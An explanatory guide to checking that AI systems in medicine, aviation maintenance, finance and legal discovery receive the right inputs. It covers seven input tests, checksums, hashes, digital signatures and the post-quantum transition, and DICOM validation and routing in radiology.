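# How to Check That an AI System Received the Right Inputs in Medicine, Aviation Maintenance, Finance and Legal Discovery

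## What counts as the right input, and how inputs go wrong

Hospitals, aircraft maintenance firms, banks and law firms use software to make or prepare decisions, and a growing share of that software is artificial intelligence (AI). Each decision is based on supplied material, such as a scan, a parts certificate, a table of prices or a folder of emails. Input checking means confirming that the system had the material the decision required. The practice is older than AI, because a competent person working from the wrong patient's X-ray makes much the same mistake as a machine.

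The *input* is everything a system receives for one decision, including files, data fields, text that software has fetched from a database, and the instructions that come with them. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act similarly defines input data as "data provided to or directly acquired by an AI system", from which the system produces its output. The words "directly acquired" matter for a system that reads its own sensors or looks up its own records, because no person supplies the data and people may not notice what the system picked up.

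A regulated decision is one that the law lets only certain people or organisations make, on certain kinds of evidence, and for which they may have to answer later. For example, a radiologist reports whether a CT scan shows a tumour. In aviation, an approved organisation decides whether an engine part may go back into service. The part may not go back without a suitable release certificate, as the judge explained in *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks* (Picken, 2026). A bank calculates how much capital it must hold against its loans and reports the figure to its supervisor. In legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, a lawyer decides what to disclose and what to withhold as confidential legal advice.

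### Seven tests

An input is right for a decision if it passes seven tests. Each one compares the material with something different.

| Test | What must be true | What the checker compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Right subject | It concerns the patient, part, account or lawsuit in question | An identifier taken from somewhere other than the file |
| Claimed source | It comes from the person, device or organisation it names | Confirmation that traces back to that source |
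| Unaltered | Nothing has changed it since a stated point | A copy from that point, or a short value computed from the data then |
| Complete | Everything this decision needs is there | A list of what should be there |
| Expected form | Fields, formats and values are of the permitted kind | A written specification |
| Current | It is recent enough for this decision | Its date and a limit on its age |
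| Reached the model | The model itself received it, in usable shape | A record of what went into the model |

Each test makes a different comparison, so passing one does not establish that an input would pass the others. Gregório and Duncan (2026) similarly write in *Data Quality Good Practice Guide*, produced for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, that a checker can evaluate each of their 19 "dimensions" of data quality independently of the others. In real failures, inputs have passed some tests and failed others.

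An input must concern the right subject, and a scan can be sharp, genuine, recent and intact but still belong to another patient. *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors* counted 151 orders for the wrong patient among 293,039 orders for imaging that involves radiation. Clinicians caught 148 of them in time, and three reached a patient. The near misses were orders that a clinician withdrew and quickly placed again for somebody else, so mistakes that nobody noticed would not show up this way. The images themselves may also look normal. In an experiment that Imaging Technology News described in *Adding Patient Picture to X-Rays Dramatically Drops Wrong Patient Errors* (2013), ten radiologists read sets of 20 pairs of X-ray images in which two to four pairs mixed two patients. They spotted about 13% of the mixed pairs, and 64% once the researchers had added photographs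 of the patients' faces.

A forged document is a wrong input even if it passes every other check, because it did not come from its stated source. Between January 2019 and July 2023, the British parts broker AOG Technics sold 60,234 aircraft engine parts with false release certificates. Picken called the forgeries "almost indistinguishable from genuine certificates", so a check of layout and fields would probably have passed them. The scheme ended after an airline asked the manufacturer Safran whether a part was authentic, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. The certificates lacked authenticity, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines in its glossary entry *authenticity* as "the property that data originated from its purported source".

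*PROV-DM*, a standard from the web standards body W3C, describes *provenance* as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data. People can forge records of this information. AOG's director, Jose Zamora, backed his certificates with 93 false shipping memos that appeared to show purchases directly from Safran. A provenance record is itself an input, so a checker who relies on one needs to test it like any other.

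*Integrity*, in the narrow sense, means that nothing has changed or gone missing since a stated point, so the result of a check depends on which point is chosen. Zamora made some of his forgeries by altering copies of about 140 apparently genuine certificates. A customer could have received such a file exactly as AOG sent it, in which case it was intact since dispatch but altered since issue. Documents can also be altered without fraud. The German researcher Kriesel reported in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that office machines were replacing digits on the pages they copied. Sixes became eights, and on one building plan the figure for a room went from 21.11 to 14.13, according to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*. Integrity checks that started when the scanner saved its file would all have passed, because the digits had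 already changed.

*Completeness* means that everything required for a particular use is present and available, according to the UK Government Data Quality Hub's *Meet the data quality dimensions* (2021). A missing email address may do no harm in a patient record, but missing allergy information can be dangerous. Nobody can therefore certify a file as complete without knowing what decision it will inform. The Hub adds that a full data set may still contain incorrect values.

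The same guide illustrates checks of form with a database of eye colours. Software can reject the entry "pale" as invalid, but it will accept "blue" for a person whose eyes are brown. Checks of form are easy to run because they need only the file and the specification, but for the same reason they cannot show whether an entry is true of the person it describes.

A document can also be too old. Gregório and Duncan describe a precision balance that is calibrated annually and was last calibrated on 20 March 2024. A few days after 20 March 2025, the calibration certificate is still genuine and unaltered, but anyone who relies on it for a new measurement has made an error. The acceptable age depends on the use. Last quarter's health figures may be recent enough for planning next year's services, but a hospital that assigns beds needs to know which beds are free now.

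In the last kind of failure, the input never arrives. Radiology Today described a case in which hospital software listed a patient's CT examination as "complete", meaning that staff had carried it out and the scanner had sent it to the image archive. Investigators found neither the images nor a radiologist's report in the archive. The images were intended for an archive and a human reader, but an AI model relying on that archive would not have received them either. Material can be lost at more points on its way to a model, because software usually resizes images, extracts text and cuts long documents before the model receives anything.

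People use the word "integrity" for different combinations of these tests. One definition in NIST's glossary includes authenticity, while NIST's separate entry for *data integrity* covers only unauthorised alteration. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, US Food and Drug Administration guidance on drug manufacturing used "data integrity" to mean completeness, consistency and accuracy together. A supplier who promises data integrity may mean one of these tests or several, so it is worth asking which.

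An input can also pass all seven tests and still be false, for example if the laboratory contaminated the sample or the witness lied in the email. The recipient of a file can usually confirm that it holds what the source produced, but whether the content is correct is a question for whoever took the measurement or wrote the document.

### Fixed-format systems and general-purpose models

A purpose-built system does one task on one kind of input. Software that measures nodules on chest CT scans, for example, can accept only files in DICOM, the international standard for storing and sending medical images with their descriptive data. It can check the scan type and body part fields and reject unsuitable files before the analysis begins.

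A general-purpose model has no single fixed task and accepts many kinds of text, images and files. It replies in fluent prose whether it receives a scan, a phone photograph of a scan, a PDF, a pasted paragraph or a mixture of these. Unless somebody puts a form in front of it, it has no required fields that would stop the process if left empty.

However, a purpose-built system is protected by the gate in front of it, and the component trained to read images may still give an answer when the image is of the wrong kind. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight systems and changed the images but not the questions. Their single-purpose classifier, running without a gate, answered Yes to 84.0% of its questions when the X-ray was replaced with a photograph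 of a cat, and to 76.6% when it was replaced with random noise. The general-purpose model Gemma-4-26B did much better with the cat, declining to answer 1,599 times and nearly always giving the reason that there was no chest. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that also takes text and images, answered Yes regardless.

So a general-purpose model can notice a bad input that a bare classifier misses, but it has no rule that works the same way every time. The organisation using the model can build an input check for it, but must decide which inputs to refuse.

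Some wrong inputs are harder to spot than a picture of a cat. In *MedObvious*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models small grids of medical images in which one panel might be wrongly oriented, show the wrong body part or come from the wrong kind of scanner. The models had to pick out the odd panel or report that there was none. The best model averaged 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for a human expert. Some models reported a fault almost every time, and Qwen3-VL-8B was right on only 2.9% of the tasks where nothing was wrong. The models tested were small or older ones, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. But the false alarms matter to anyone who plans to have a model check its own inputs, because success at catching planted errors means little without a measure of how often the model flags good inputs.

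### Why the output rarely gives a wrong input away

Suppose a model receives patient B's scan under patient A's name and describes it perfectly. The report will be well written and medically sensible, but it will describe the wrong patient. A reviewer who sees only the report has little to compare it with. They might notice the error if the report mentions an organ that patient A no longer has, but more often, reports on two people with the same complaint are very similar.

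Lotfinia and colleagues measured something close to this. In the four systems that did use the image, substituting another patient's X-ray with the same correct answer left between 74.3% and 82.3% of the correct answers unchanged. Because those answers were still correct, someone monitoring only accuracy could miss that the system had looked at the wrong patient's X-ray. When the researchers substituted X-rays for which the opposite answer was correct, the four systems changed only 48.4% to 59.5% of their originally correct answers, although all of those answers were now wrong. Stated confidence did not help, because the systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region that radiologists had marked.

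That study used open-weight models and simple questions. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models. On images with a visible lesion, the models were right 82.9% to 88.8% of the time. After the researchers digitally erased the lesion, the models still reported it on 41.1% to 61.6% of 219 images. They also reported lesions on 9.0% to 30.9% of images that had never contained one, so a general tendency to report lesions explains part of the result, but probably not most of it. Whatever the cause, nobody could tell from such an answer that the lesion had been erased.

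Questioning the model cannot replace checking the file. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) found no sign that a model gives up a diagnosis more readily when it has received a blank placeholder instead of the image.

### Errors that input checks do not address

An input error is a fault in what the system received for one decision. If the model received the correct scan but missed the fracture, that is a reasoning error, and checking the files would not have prevented it. Faults in training data are in the examples the developer used to build the model, and they can affect every later decision of the same sort. The AI Act distinguishes training data from input data. A developer uses training data to fit the adjustable numbers inside a model, before anyone gives it a case to decide.

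The kinds of error are easy to confuse because they all produce a wrong answer. The most direct way to tell them apart is to run the system again with the right input. If the answer is now correct, the input was probably at fault, and if it is still wrong, the model may be. A single rerun is weak evidence because many models' answers vary from one run to the next, and this test is possible only if someone kept the original input.

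Input checks can't show whether a model uses the input it receives. LLaVA-Med-7B answered Yes to every question, whichever X-ray it received. A hospital could confirm that every image passes all seven tests and still get answers that don't depend on the patient's scan.

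## Detecting changed data with checksums, hashes and signatures

The test for unaltered data suits software best of the seven, because a program can run it without understanding the content. The program computes a short value from the data and stores it or sends it with the data. Later, anyone with the data can repeat the computation. If the two values differ, something has changed in between.

Six tools use or extend this idea. They differ mostly in who could alter the data and still supply a value that matches.

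| Tool | Main purpose | Who could alter the data and supply a matching value |
|---|---|---|
| Check digits | Catching typing mistakes | Anyone |
| Cyclic redundancy check | Catching damage in storage or transmission | Anyone |
| Cryptographic hash | Catching any change at all | Anyone who can also replace the stored hash |
| Keyed hash | Catching changes by outsiders | Anyone who has the shared secret key |
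| Digital signature | Showing which key holder approved the data | Only someone with the signer's private key |
| Trusted timestamp | Showing that data existed by a certain time | Only someone with the timestamp authority's private key |

### Check digits and cyclic redundancy checks

A check digit is an extra digit calculated from the rest of a number and added to it. Banks in Europe and many other countries identify accounts by an IBAN (International Bank Account Number), whose third and fourth characters are check digits.

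Take the specimen number GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32. To test it, move the first four characters to the end and replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. This gives 3214282912345698765432161182. The IBAN passes if dividing that number by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. A person can do the division in pieces, writing each remainder in front of the next group of digits:

| Digits to divide by 97 | Remainder |
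|---|---|
| 321428291 | 70 |
| 70 followed by 2345698 | 29 |
| 29 followed by 7654321 | 24 |
| 24 followed by 61182 | 1 |

If a clerk types the last digit of the account number as 3 instead of 2, the long number grows by 1,000,000, the remainder becomes 28 and the bank's software rejects the IBAN. The test catches every mistake in a single digit, because such a mistake changes the long number by 1 to 9 times a power of ten, which 97 never divides exactly. It also catches any swap of two neighbouring digits. A more thoroughly garbled number still passes about once in 97 times.

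The IBAN check-digit test cannot detect a correctly typed IBAN that belongs to the wrong person. It also doesn't stop fraud, because the rule for calculating the check digits is public. Someone who wants to divert the money to the account ending in 33 can calculate that its check digits are 55, and GB55 WEST 1234 5698 7654 33 passes the test.

A *cyclic redundancy check* (CRC) also keeps a remainder, but for a whole file or message. The software treats the data as one long binary number and divides it by a fixed pattern, using arithmetic without carrying. ZIP files, PNG images and Ethernet networks all use a 32-bit version. This version catches every error confined to a run of 32 bits or fewer, which includes much of the damage that a noisy cable causes.

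Heavier damage can escape detection by chance. A 32-bit remainder has 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible values. If corruption scrambles a file at random, its new remainder is equally likely to be any of them, and only one matches the stored value. The check therefore misses about one in 4.3 billion randomly corrupted files. If one transfer in 10,000 is corrupted this way, about one file in 43 trillion arrives damaged and unnoticed.

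Those odds don't apply when someone alters data on purpose. The simplest attack is to change the file, compute the new CRC and replace the old one. An attacker who can't replace the old CRC can still change the file without changing its CRC. Flipping a particular set of bits alters the CRC in the same way in every file of the same length, so the attacker can predict the effect of any edit. They can make the change they want and then adjust four other bytes to restore the original CRC, which takes a computer almost no time.

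### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash removes that predictability. The most common one, SHA-256, turns data of any size into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters. The value for the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and with a capital H it begins 185f8db3. A forger who wants a false document to match an existing hash has no known method better than trying variations, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits.

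The older hashes MD5 and SHA-1 have lost part of this protection. In 2004 researchers led by Xiaoyun Wang published *collisions* for MD5, pairs of different inputs with the same hash value. In 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 value. A forger can prepare two such documents in advance, get the harmless one approved and later substitute the harmful one, which still matches the recorded hash.

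However, these attacks require someone to construct both files. There is no publicly known practical way to make a file that matches one the forger had no part in making. Among a billion different files, the chance that any two share an MD5 value by accident is roughly one in 700 billion billion. MD5 and SHA-1 are therefore still adequate for finding duplicates, as long as nobody who supplied the files would gain from making two different ones look identical. Where somebody might gain, as in a lawsuit, SHA-256 avoids this risk with little extra computation.

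A hash reveals tampering only if the intruder cannot change the hash as well. If a supplier puts a file and its hash in the same folder, an intruder who can change one can change both. The recipient needs to get the hash by another route or rely on a method that outsiders cannot use.

### Keyed hashes, signatures and timestamps

A *keyed hash*, usually HMAC, mixes a secret key into the computation, so an intruder without the key cannot produce a matching value for altered data. It suits two systems that exchange messages frequently, such as a price feed and a bank. The recipient checks a message by recomputing its value, so both systems need the same key. In a dispute, an outsider therefore could not tell which of them had created the message. A keyed hash also does not expire, so yesterday's price message would pass again today unless it contains a date or a running number that the recipient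 checks.

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer's software hashes the document and combines the hash with a *private key* that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the result with the matching *public key*, which the signer can publish because it cannot be used to sign. According to a draft of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), digital signatures authenticate identity, integrity and source, and support non-repudiation, meaning that signers cannot easily deny having signed. *The Future of Digital Signatures in a Post-Quantum World* contrasts them with a simple checksum, which does not tie the data to any person or organisation.

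The recipient still needs to know whose public key it is. A *certificate authority*, an organisation that confirms who holds which key, issues a certificate naming the holder and signs it with its own key. The recipient has to trust the authority as well as the signer. If a thief copies the private key, the thief's signatures will verify until someone cancels the certificate and the recipient's software receives notice of the cancellation. DICOM files and aircraft release certificates can both carry digital signatures.

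A signer can set their computer's clock to any date, so a signature alone is poor evidence of when somebody signed. To get a *trusted timestamp*, the document's owner sends its hash to an independent authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. The timestamp shows that the document existed by that time, but the document may be much older. The authority never sees the document, so a forged one can also get a valid timestamp.

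### Manifests and missing files

A *manifest* lists every file that should be present, with an identifier and a hash for each. It allows software to detect a missing file, which hashes alone cannot do because there is no file left to hash. Suppose a manifest lists 500 files and a folder also contains 500. The counts match, but comparing the files one by one may show that one listed file is missing, one file in the folder is not on the list, and a third has a hash that does not match the manifest. All three problems need investigating.

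Someone who deletes a file can also delete its line from the manifest so that the two still match, which means the manifest needs protection too. The sender can sign it, or compute a hash of the whole manifest and leave that hash with someone who can't access the folder. The hash covers all 500 files, because hiding a change to any of them would require changing the manifest. This protection starts only when someone writes the manifest, and a document that was never listed will not show up as missing.

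### Unchanged is different from correct

All these tools compare data with an earlier state of the same data. If a clerk attaches patient B's scan to patient A's request and the software then computes a hash, the scan will pass verification at every later step. A failed export can leave a folder of empty files, and if the software writes the manifest afterwards, every file will match its entry. The SHA-256 value of an empty file always begins with e3b0c442, so a checker can at least search for that value.

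Hashes can also produce false alarms. Saving a PNG image with a different compression setting can change the hash without changing any pixels, and converting a text file between Windows and Linux line endings changes the hash without changing the words. A mismatch shows only that the bytes differ, so someone then has to find out whether the difference matters. One remedy is to keep the original file and its hash, and to treat every converted version as a new item with its own hash. Another is to hash only the part that should stay constant, such as the pixels. In a medical image, though, the patient's name is usually in the descriptive data, so a hash of the pixels would not detect a change to the name.

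Signatures have a similar limit. A valid signature is good evidence that a particular key was used to sign particular data, but the signer may have been lying, careless or deceived. If Jose Zamora had signed AOG Technics' false shipping memos with the company's own key, the signatures would have verified. They would have made it harder for him to deny in court that he sent the memos, but they would not have kept a bad part out of an engine. Signatures would have offered more protection against a forged Safran certificate, because he could not have produced Safran's signature without its private key. That protection works only if the customer insists on a signature and checks whose it is.

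### Signatures on records kept for decades

Some signed records must still serve as evidence after 30 years. By then the signature may have become easy to forge, even if the file is intact. RSA, one of the most widely used signature methods, depends on the difficulty of *factoring* a very large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. Anyone who finds them can reconstruct the private key and sign anything, with any date. Genuine old signatures would then lose their value as evidence, because a forgery would look just like them.

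Short RSA keys have already been broken. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes using a desktop computer to factor the 512-bit keys of E-Certify, a defunct Canadian certificate authority that the Netscape browser trusted in 1999. In the same month, an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number, the second factoring record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Ivezic still considered 2,048-bit keys out of reach of ordinary computers.

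TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported a way to forge signatures without factoring the key. The technique is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) reported that in November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, made 1,024-bit signatures easier to forge and keys of that size easier to factor. Keys of 2,048 bits and above remained secure. An archive that still relies on 1,024-bit signatures should treat them as weak evidence unless other evidence establishes the date and content of the records.

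A large quantum computer would break RSA at every size in use, along with *elliptic-curve* signatures, a family that uses shorter keys. Nobody has built such a machine, but standards bodies have started moving to *post-quantum* algorithms, which should resist one. The final version of the transition report, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), covers both signatures and methods for agreeing on secret keys. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the report's timetable is that NIST will deprecate the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Under a separate executive order, the most sensitive US federal systems must use post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Encryption Consulting, a vendor in this field, explains that "deprecated" in practice rules a method out for new federal systems, and that people should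 treat a "disallowed" signature method as forgeable. By that advice, if a record is signed with RSA in 2026 and kept for 30 years, people should treat its signature as forgeable for the last two decades.

These dates bind US federal agencies, and other organisations can use them for planning. Earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, so the dates leave less time than they seem to. EconoTimes also cites an October 2026 US audit in which none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices the auditors examined.

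The advice became more urgent on 2 December 2026, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military systems to speed up the move to post-quantum methods. For equipment that cannot switch yet, NSA guidance allows 3,072-bit RSA or the elliptic curve P-384 as a stopgap, and 2,048-bit RSA only where older systems require it.

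The guidance does not identify any broken method, so specialists have tried to infer one from its list of methods to look for. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the list covers them and omits RSA. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, was more cautious. NIST rates the 256-bit curve P-256 as equal in strength to 3,072-bit RSA, so it is odd that the NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA and not P-256. He saw two possible explanations, that P-256 has weakened or that the NSA knows of no old equipment that needs it. The Chrome browser's decision to stop trusting P-256 in certificates used to authenticate other certificates made him lean towards weakness, but he could not say how much. The inference that 256-bit curves are weak is plausible but unconfirmed,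 and it is reason enough not to sign a new long-lived record with one when a stronger method is available.

The main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, uses mathematical structures called lattices. In November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers found that against the current standards, the attack needs far more computation than older methods, which are already far from practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says the attack will probably improve, but recommends continuing the transition to post-quantum cryptography. It advises users to choose the highest security level that each application supports, consider combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and build systems that let them replace a method quickly. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident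 in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. For records that must last, NIST's SLH-DSA standard is an alternative based on hash functions instead of lattices.

Adopting a new method does not help much while recipients still accept the old one, because a forger will use that instead. Valsorda makes this point about every key a system trusts. Hardware can also delay the change. Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256, so a device that signs its own files may need replacing.

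Changing the method for new signatures does not protect records already in the archive. A signed PDF can include the certificates, proof that nobody had cancelled them, and a trusted timestamp, so that a reader can check it after the certificates expire. But the timestamp is also a signature, so it ages too. While the old signature is still hard to forge, the archive needs to obtain a new timestamp, made with a stronger method, that covers the document and all its old evidence. Once forging the old signature becomes practical, a new timestamp shows only that the file existed on the later date, when someone could already have forged it. Encryption Consulting calls this renewal the least solved part of post-quantum document signing.

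An archive can depend less on signatures by using hashes. In their 2024 draft, Moody and colleagues did not expect the post-quantum transition to require replacing the standards for hash functions and keyed hashes. If an archive deposits the SHA-256 hash of its manifest with an independent body today, and that body keeps a reliable record of the date, it will still be possible to check the files even if every RSA signature in them can be forged.

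## Medicine: checking that the right scan of the right patient arrived

Most checks in a radiology department, unlike a hash, compare a scan with something outside it, such as the doctor's order, the patient's wristband or a rule about which scans an algorithm may read. These comparisons rely on the descriptive data that DICOM stores with each image.

A DICOM file contains the pixels and a *header*, a long list of named fields about the patient, the examination and the scanner settings. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the files are organised into *studies* (a patient's examinations), each containing one or more *series* (sets of related images), which in turn contain individual images. Each study, series and image has a *unique identifier*, a long number that nothing else in DICOM should share. A chest CT can include several series and hundreds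 of images.

### From the order to the archive

Suppose a doctor orders a chest CT. The hospital's scheduling software gives the order an *accession number* and adds it to a worklist that the scanner can read. When the patient arrives, the technologist asks for two identifiers, usually full name and date of birth, and compares the answers with the order. If they differ, the scan should wait until someone finds out why. If they match, the technologist selects the patient's entry on the worklist, and the scanner copies the name, patient number and accession number into the header of every image file.

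Copying patient details from the worklist prevents typing mistakes. But if the technologist selects the wrong line, the scanner writes another person's details into hundreds of files. Comparing headers later won't find a mismatch, because the files all agree with each other and with a real order. Staff may notice the error only when the other patient arrives and the worklist shows that patient's scan as done.

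The archive then compares the patient and accession numbers with the hospital's records. If it finds no match, it typically puts the study in a queue for staff to resolve. To find missing images, the scanner can use a DICOM service called *storage commitment*. The scanner sends the archive a list of image identifiers, with a request to take responsibility for storing those images. The archive reports any it doesn't hold, and the scanner can send those again. The list is like a manifest without hashes, and the check covers only the images on it.

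Software can't always recognise a second copy of an image by its unique identifier. Li, Dapamede and colleagues examined 2,486,502 chest X-ray images at Emory University in *Systematic Detection and Correction of DICOM Label Discrepancies* and found 1,782 duplicates that had their own identifiers. Software that only counted identifiers would have treated each duplicate as a new image.

### How often the patient is wrong

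The measured rate of wrong-patient errors depends heavily on how people look for them. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* (Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues, 2019) cites 67 known errors in 1.7 million examinations at one large hospital, or about one in 25,000. That is a minimum, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed.

The same team fitted cameras to portable X-ray machines at Emory University Hospital, so that every X-ray came with a photograph of the patient. Staff found two wrong-patient errors in about 8,000 examinations, or one in 4,000, although two cases are too few for a reliable rate. In one case, a trainee radiologist compared a woman's abdominal X-ray with one taken six days earlier and saw that the photographs showed different women. The radiologist who read the earlier X-ray had not looked at its photograph. In two further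 laboratory experiments, photographs raised the detection rate for deliberate mismatches from 0% to 94.4% in one and from 31% to 77% in the other.

Other estimates vary just as much. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* cites a misfiling rate of 0.075% for X-rays, about one in 1,300, and a near-miss rate of 0.002% from another study. It also notes that in 2021–2022, the most common error reported to England's Care Quality Commission under the radiation rules was an examination meant for someone else. *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff* covers 7,287 incidents, in which the wrong patient, study or procedure accounted for 28.9% of the injuries and 35% of the near misses. Those are shares of reported incidents, so they don't show how often an examination goes wrong.

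Software can also compare the anatomy shown in two scans. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, a neural network judged whether two chest X-rays showed the same person and was right more than 95% of the time. A hospital could use such a network to check that each new X-ray shows the same person as earlier ones filed under the same name.

Wrong-patient errors are rare, so most alarms would be false. Suppose the network is right for 95% of matching pairs and 95% of mismatched pairs, and that 0.075% of X-rays are misfiled. Among 100,000 X-rays, it would catch about 71 of the 75 errors but raise about 5,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. The method also needs a correctly filed earlier image of the patient. The check makes most sense before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as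 surgery, when a second look is worth the time.

### Routing the study and choosing a series

Once the study is in the archive, a program called a router compares the study's header fields with a set of rules to determine which algorithms should receive it. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* lists the rules at one site. An algorithm that looked for hip fractures received X-rays with the study description "PELVIS" from certain scanners, and an algorithm for liver transplants required the description "ABDOMEN FOR LIVER DONOR WITH CONTRAST". When a study matches no rule, the router usually does nothing and reports no error, because most studies are not meant for most algorithms.

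At the Mayo Clinic, algorithms could stop receiving scans without any alarm. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms there that together run more than 10,000 times a week. One of them, which traces nerve fibres in brain MRI scans, stopped running after a series description changed. The team noticed from a weekly email of run counts and a control chart. Before systematic monitoring began in 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing.

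A weekly count works well for detecting that every scan has stopped arriving. If only 3% of eligible scans stopped matching the rule, though, the count would probably stay within its normal range. Comparing a list of eligible examinations with a list of those the algorithm processed would find the missing 3%, as long as the list of eligible examinations did not depend on the same faulty description.

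An AI system can receive the right study but the wrong series. A CT study may include a *localiser* (a flat overview image used to plan the scan), thin slices, views in other planes, and several versions made with different *reconstruction kernels* (settings that make the picture smoother or sharper). Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that headers are often not enough to choose between them, because names vary and fields may be incomplete.

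*A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization* (Wen, Quinsten and colleagues, 2026) reports how often CT series lack information about contrast, the injected dye that makes blood vessels and organs show up. The information was missing from 413 of 963 series at University Hospital Essen and from 105 of 113 in a public collection. A rule that depends on that field must either reject these series or use a guessed value.

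Their own system, Orchestrate, works out the body region, contrast and kernel from the pixels. In three selection tasks, it chose correctly for 217 of 222 series (97.7%). But it still uses slice positions from the header, and almost 97% of the CT studies used to develop its models came from one manufacturer's scanners. A hospital with other scanners would need to test Orchestrate on its own scans first.

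### What DICOM validation can and cannot test

*Conformance validation* compares a file with the DICOM standard. Some fields must have a value, others must be present but may be empty, and many are optional. The patient's name and number may be empty, so a CT file can be valid without identifying the patient. The standard also allows unevenly spaced slices. A hospital that needs a name, or uses an algorithm that needs even spacing, has to add its own rule.

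| Check | What the software compares | Example of a fault that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | The header with the list for this type of image | The name of the wrong person |
| Permitted values | Each entry with the allowed codes or format | A valid code for the wrong body part |
| Slice count and spacing | The slices with an expected number and an even interval | Missing slices at one end, if nobody supplied the expected number |
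| Orientation | The direction values with each other and across slices | Left and right swapped because someone entered the patient's position wrongly |
| Pixel interpretation | The image size, number format and scaling values with the data | A realistic tumour that someone has added |

To check the spacing between slices, the software calculates each slice's position from its header. The header gives the position of the slice's first pixel, *p*, in millimetres, and two directions, *r* along the rows and *c* down the columns. The cross product *n* = *r* × *c* is perpendicular to the slice, and *d* = *p* · *n* is the slice's position in that direction. For an ordinary horizontal slice, *d* is the height along the body. The software sorts the slices by *d* and subtracts each value from the next. If the slices are at 100, 102.5, 105 and 110 mm, the last gap is 5 mm and the others are 2.5 mm,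 so one slice is probably missing.

Pixel interpretation matters because the stored numbers are usually not the densities that a CT algorithm needs. Those are in Hounsfield units (HU), on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. The software calculates them as

HU = slope × stored value + intercept,

with the slope and intercept taken from the header. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is −1,024, a stored value of 1,064 becomes 40 HU, which is typical of soft tissue. Software that ignored the intercept would read 1,064 HU and take the tissue for bone. A scan saved as an ordinary picture file loses these fields.

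Validation does not assess the content of free text, which could contain instructions aimed at a model. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (Sconfienza, 2026) warns of pipelines that are "standards-compliant but functionally broken" and attributes many failures to partial implementation or inconsistent settings across vendors.

The algorithm's own acceptance checks can be stricter. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes software that screens CT scans for fatty liver. The software requires a procedure code for a scan without contrast, then examines the images to confirm that no contrast is present, then checks that the slices have a suitable and uniform thickness. Contrast raises the liver's density and can hide the fat, so it is sensible to check for it twice. The image check doesn't depend on the procedure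 code, so it can catch a scan that was coded incorrectly.

Acceptance limits often come from experience. At Mayo, an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing on scans from a new type of CT scanner. Cook and colleagues traced the failures to images larger than 512 × 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm. The program often ran for over an hour on large scans before it stopped. The team changed the routing rules to exclude these scans, so specialists can start outlining the arteries by hand straight away.

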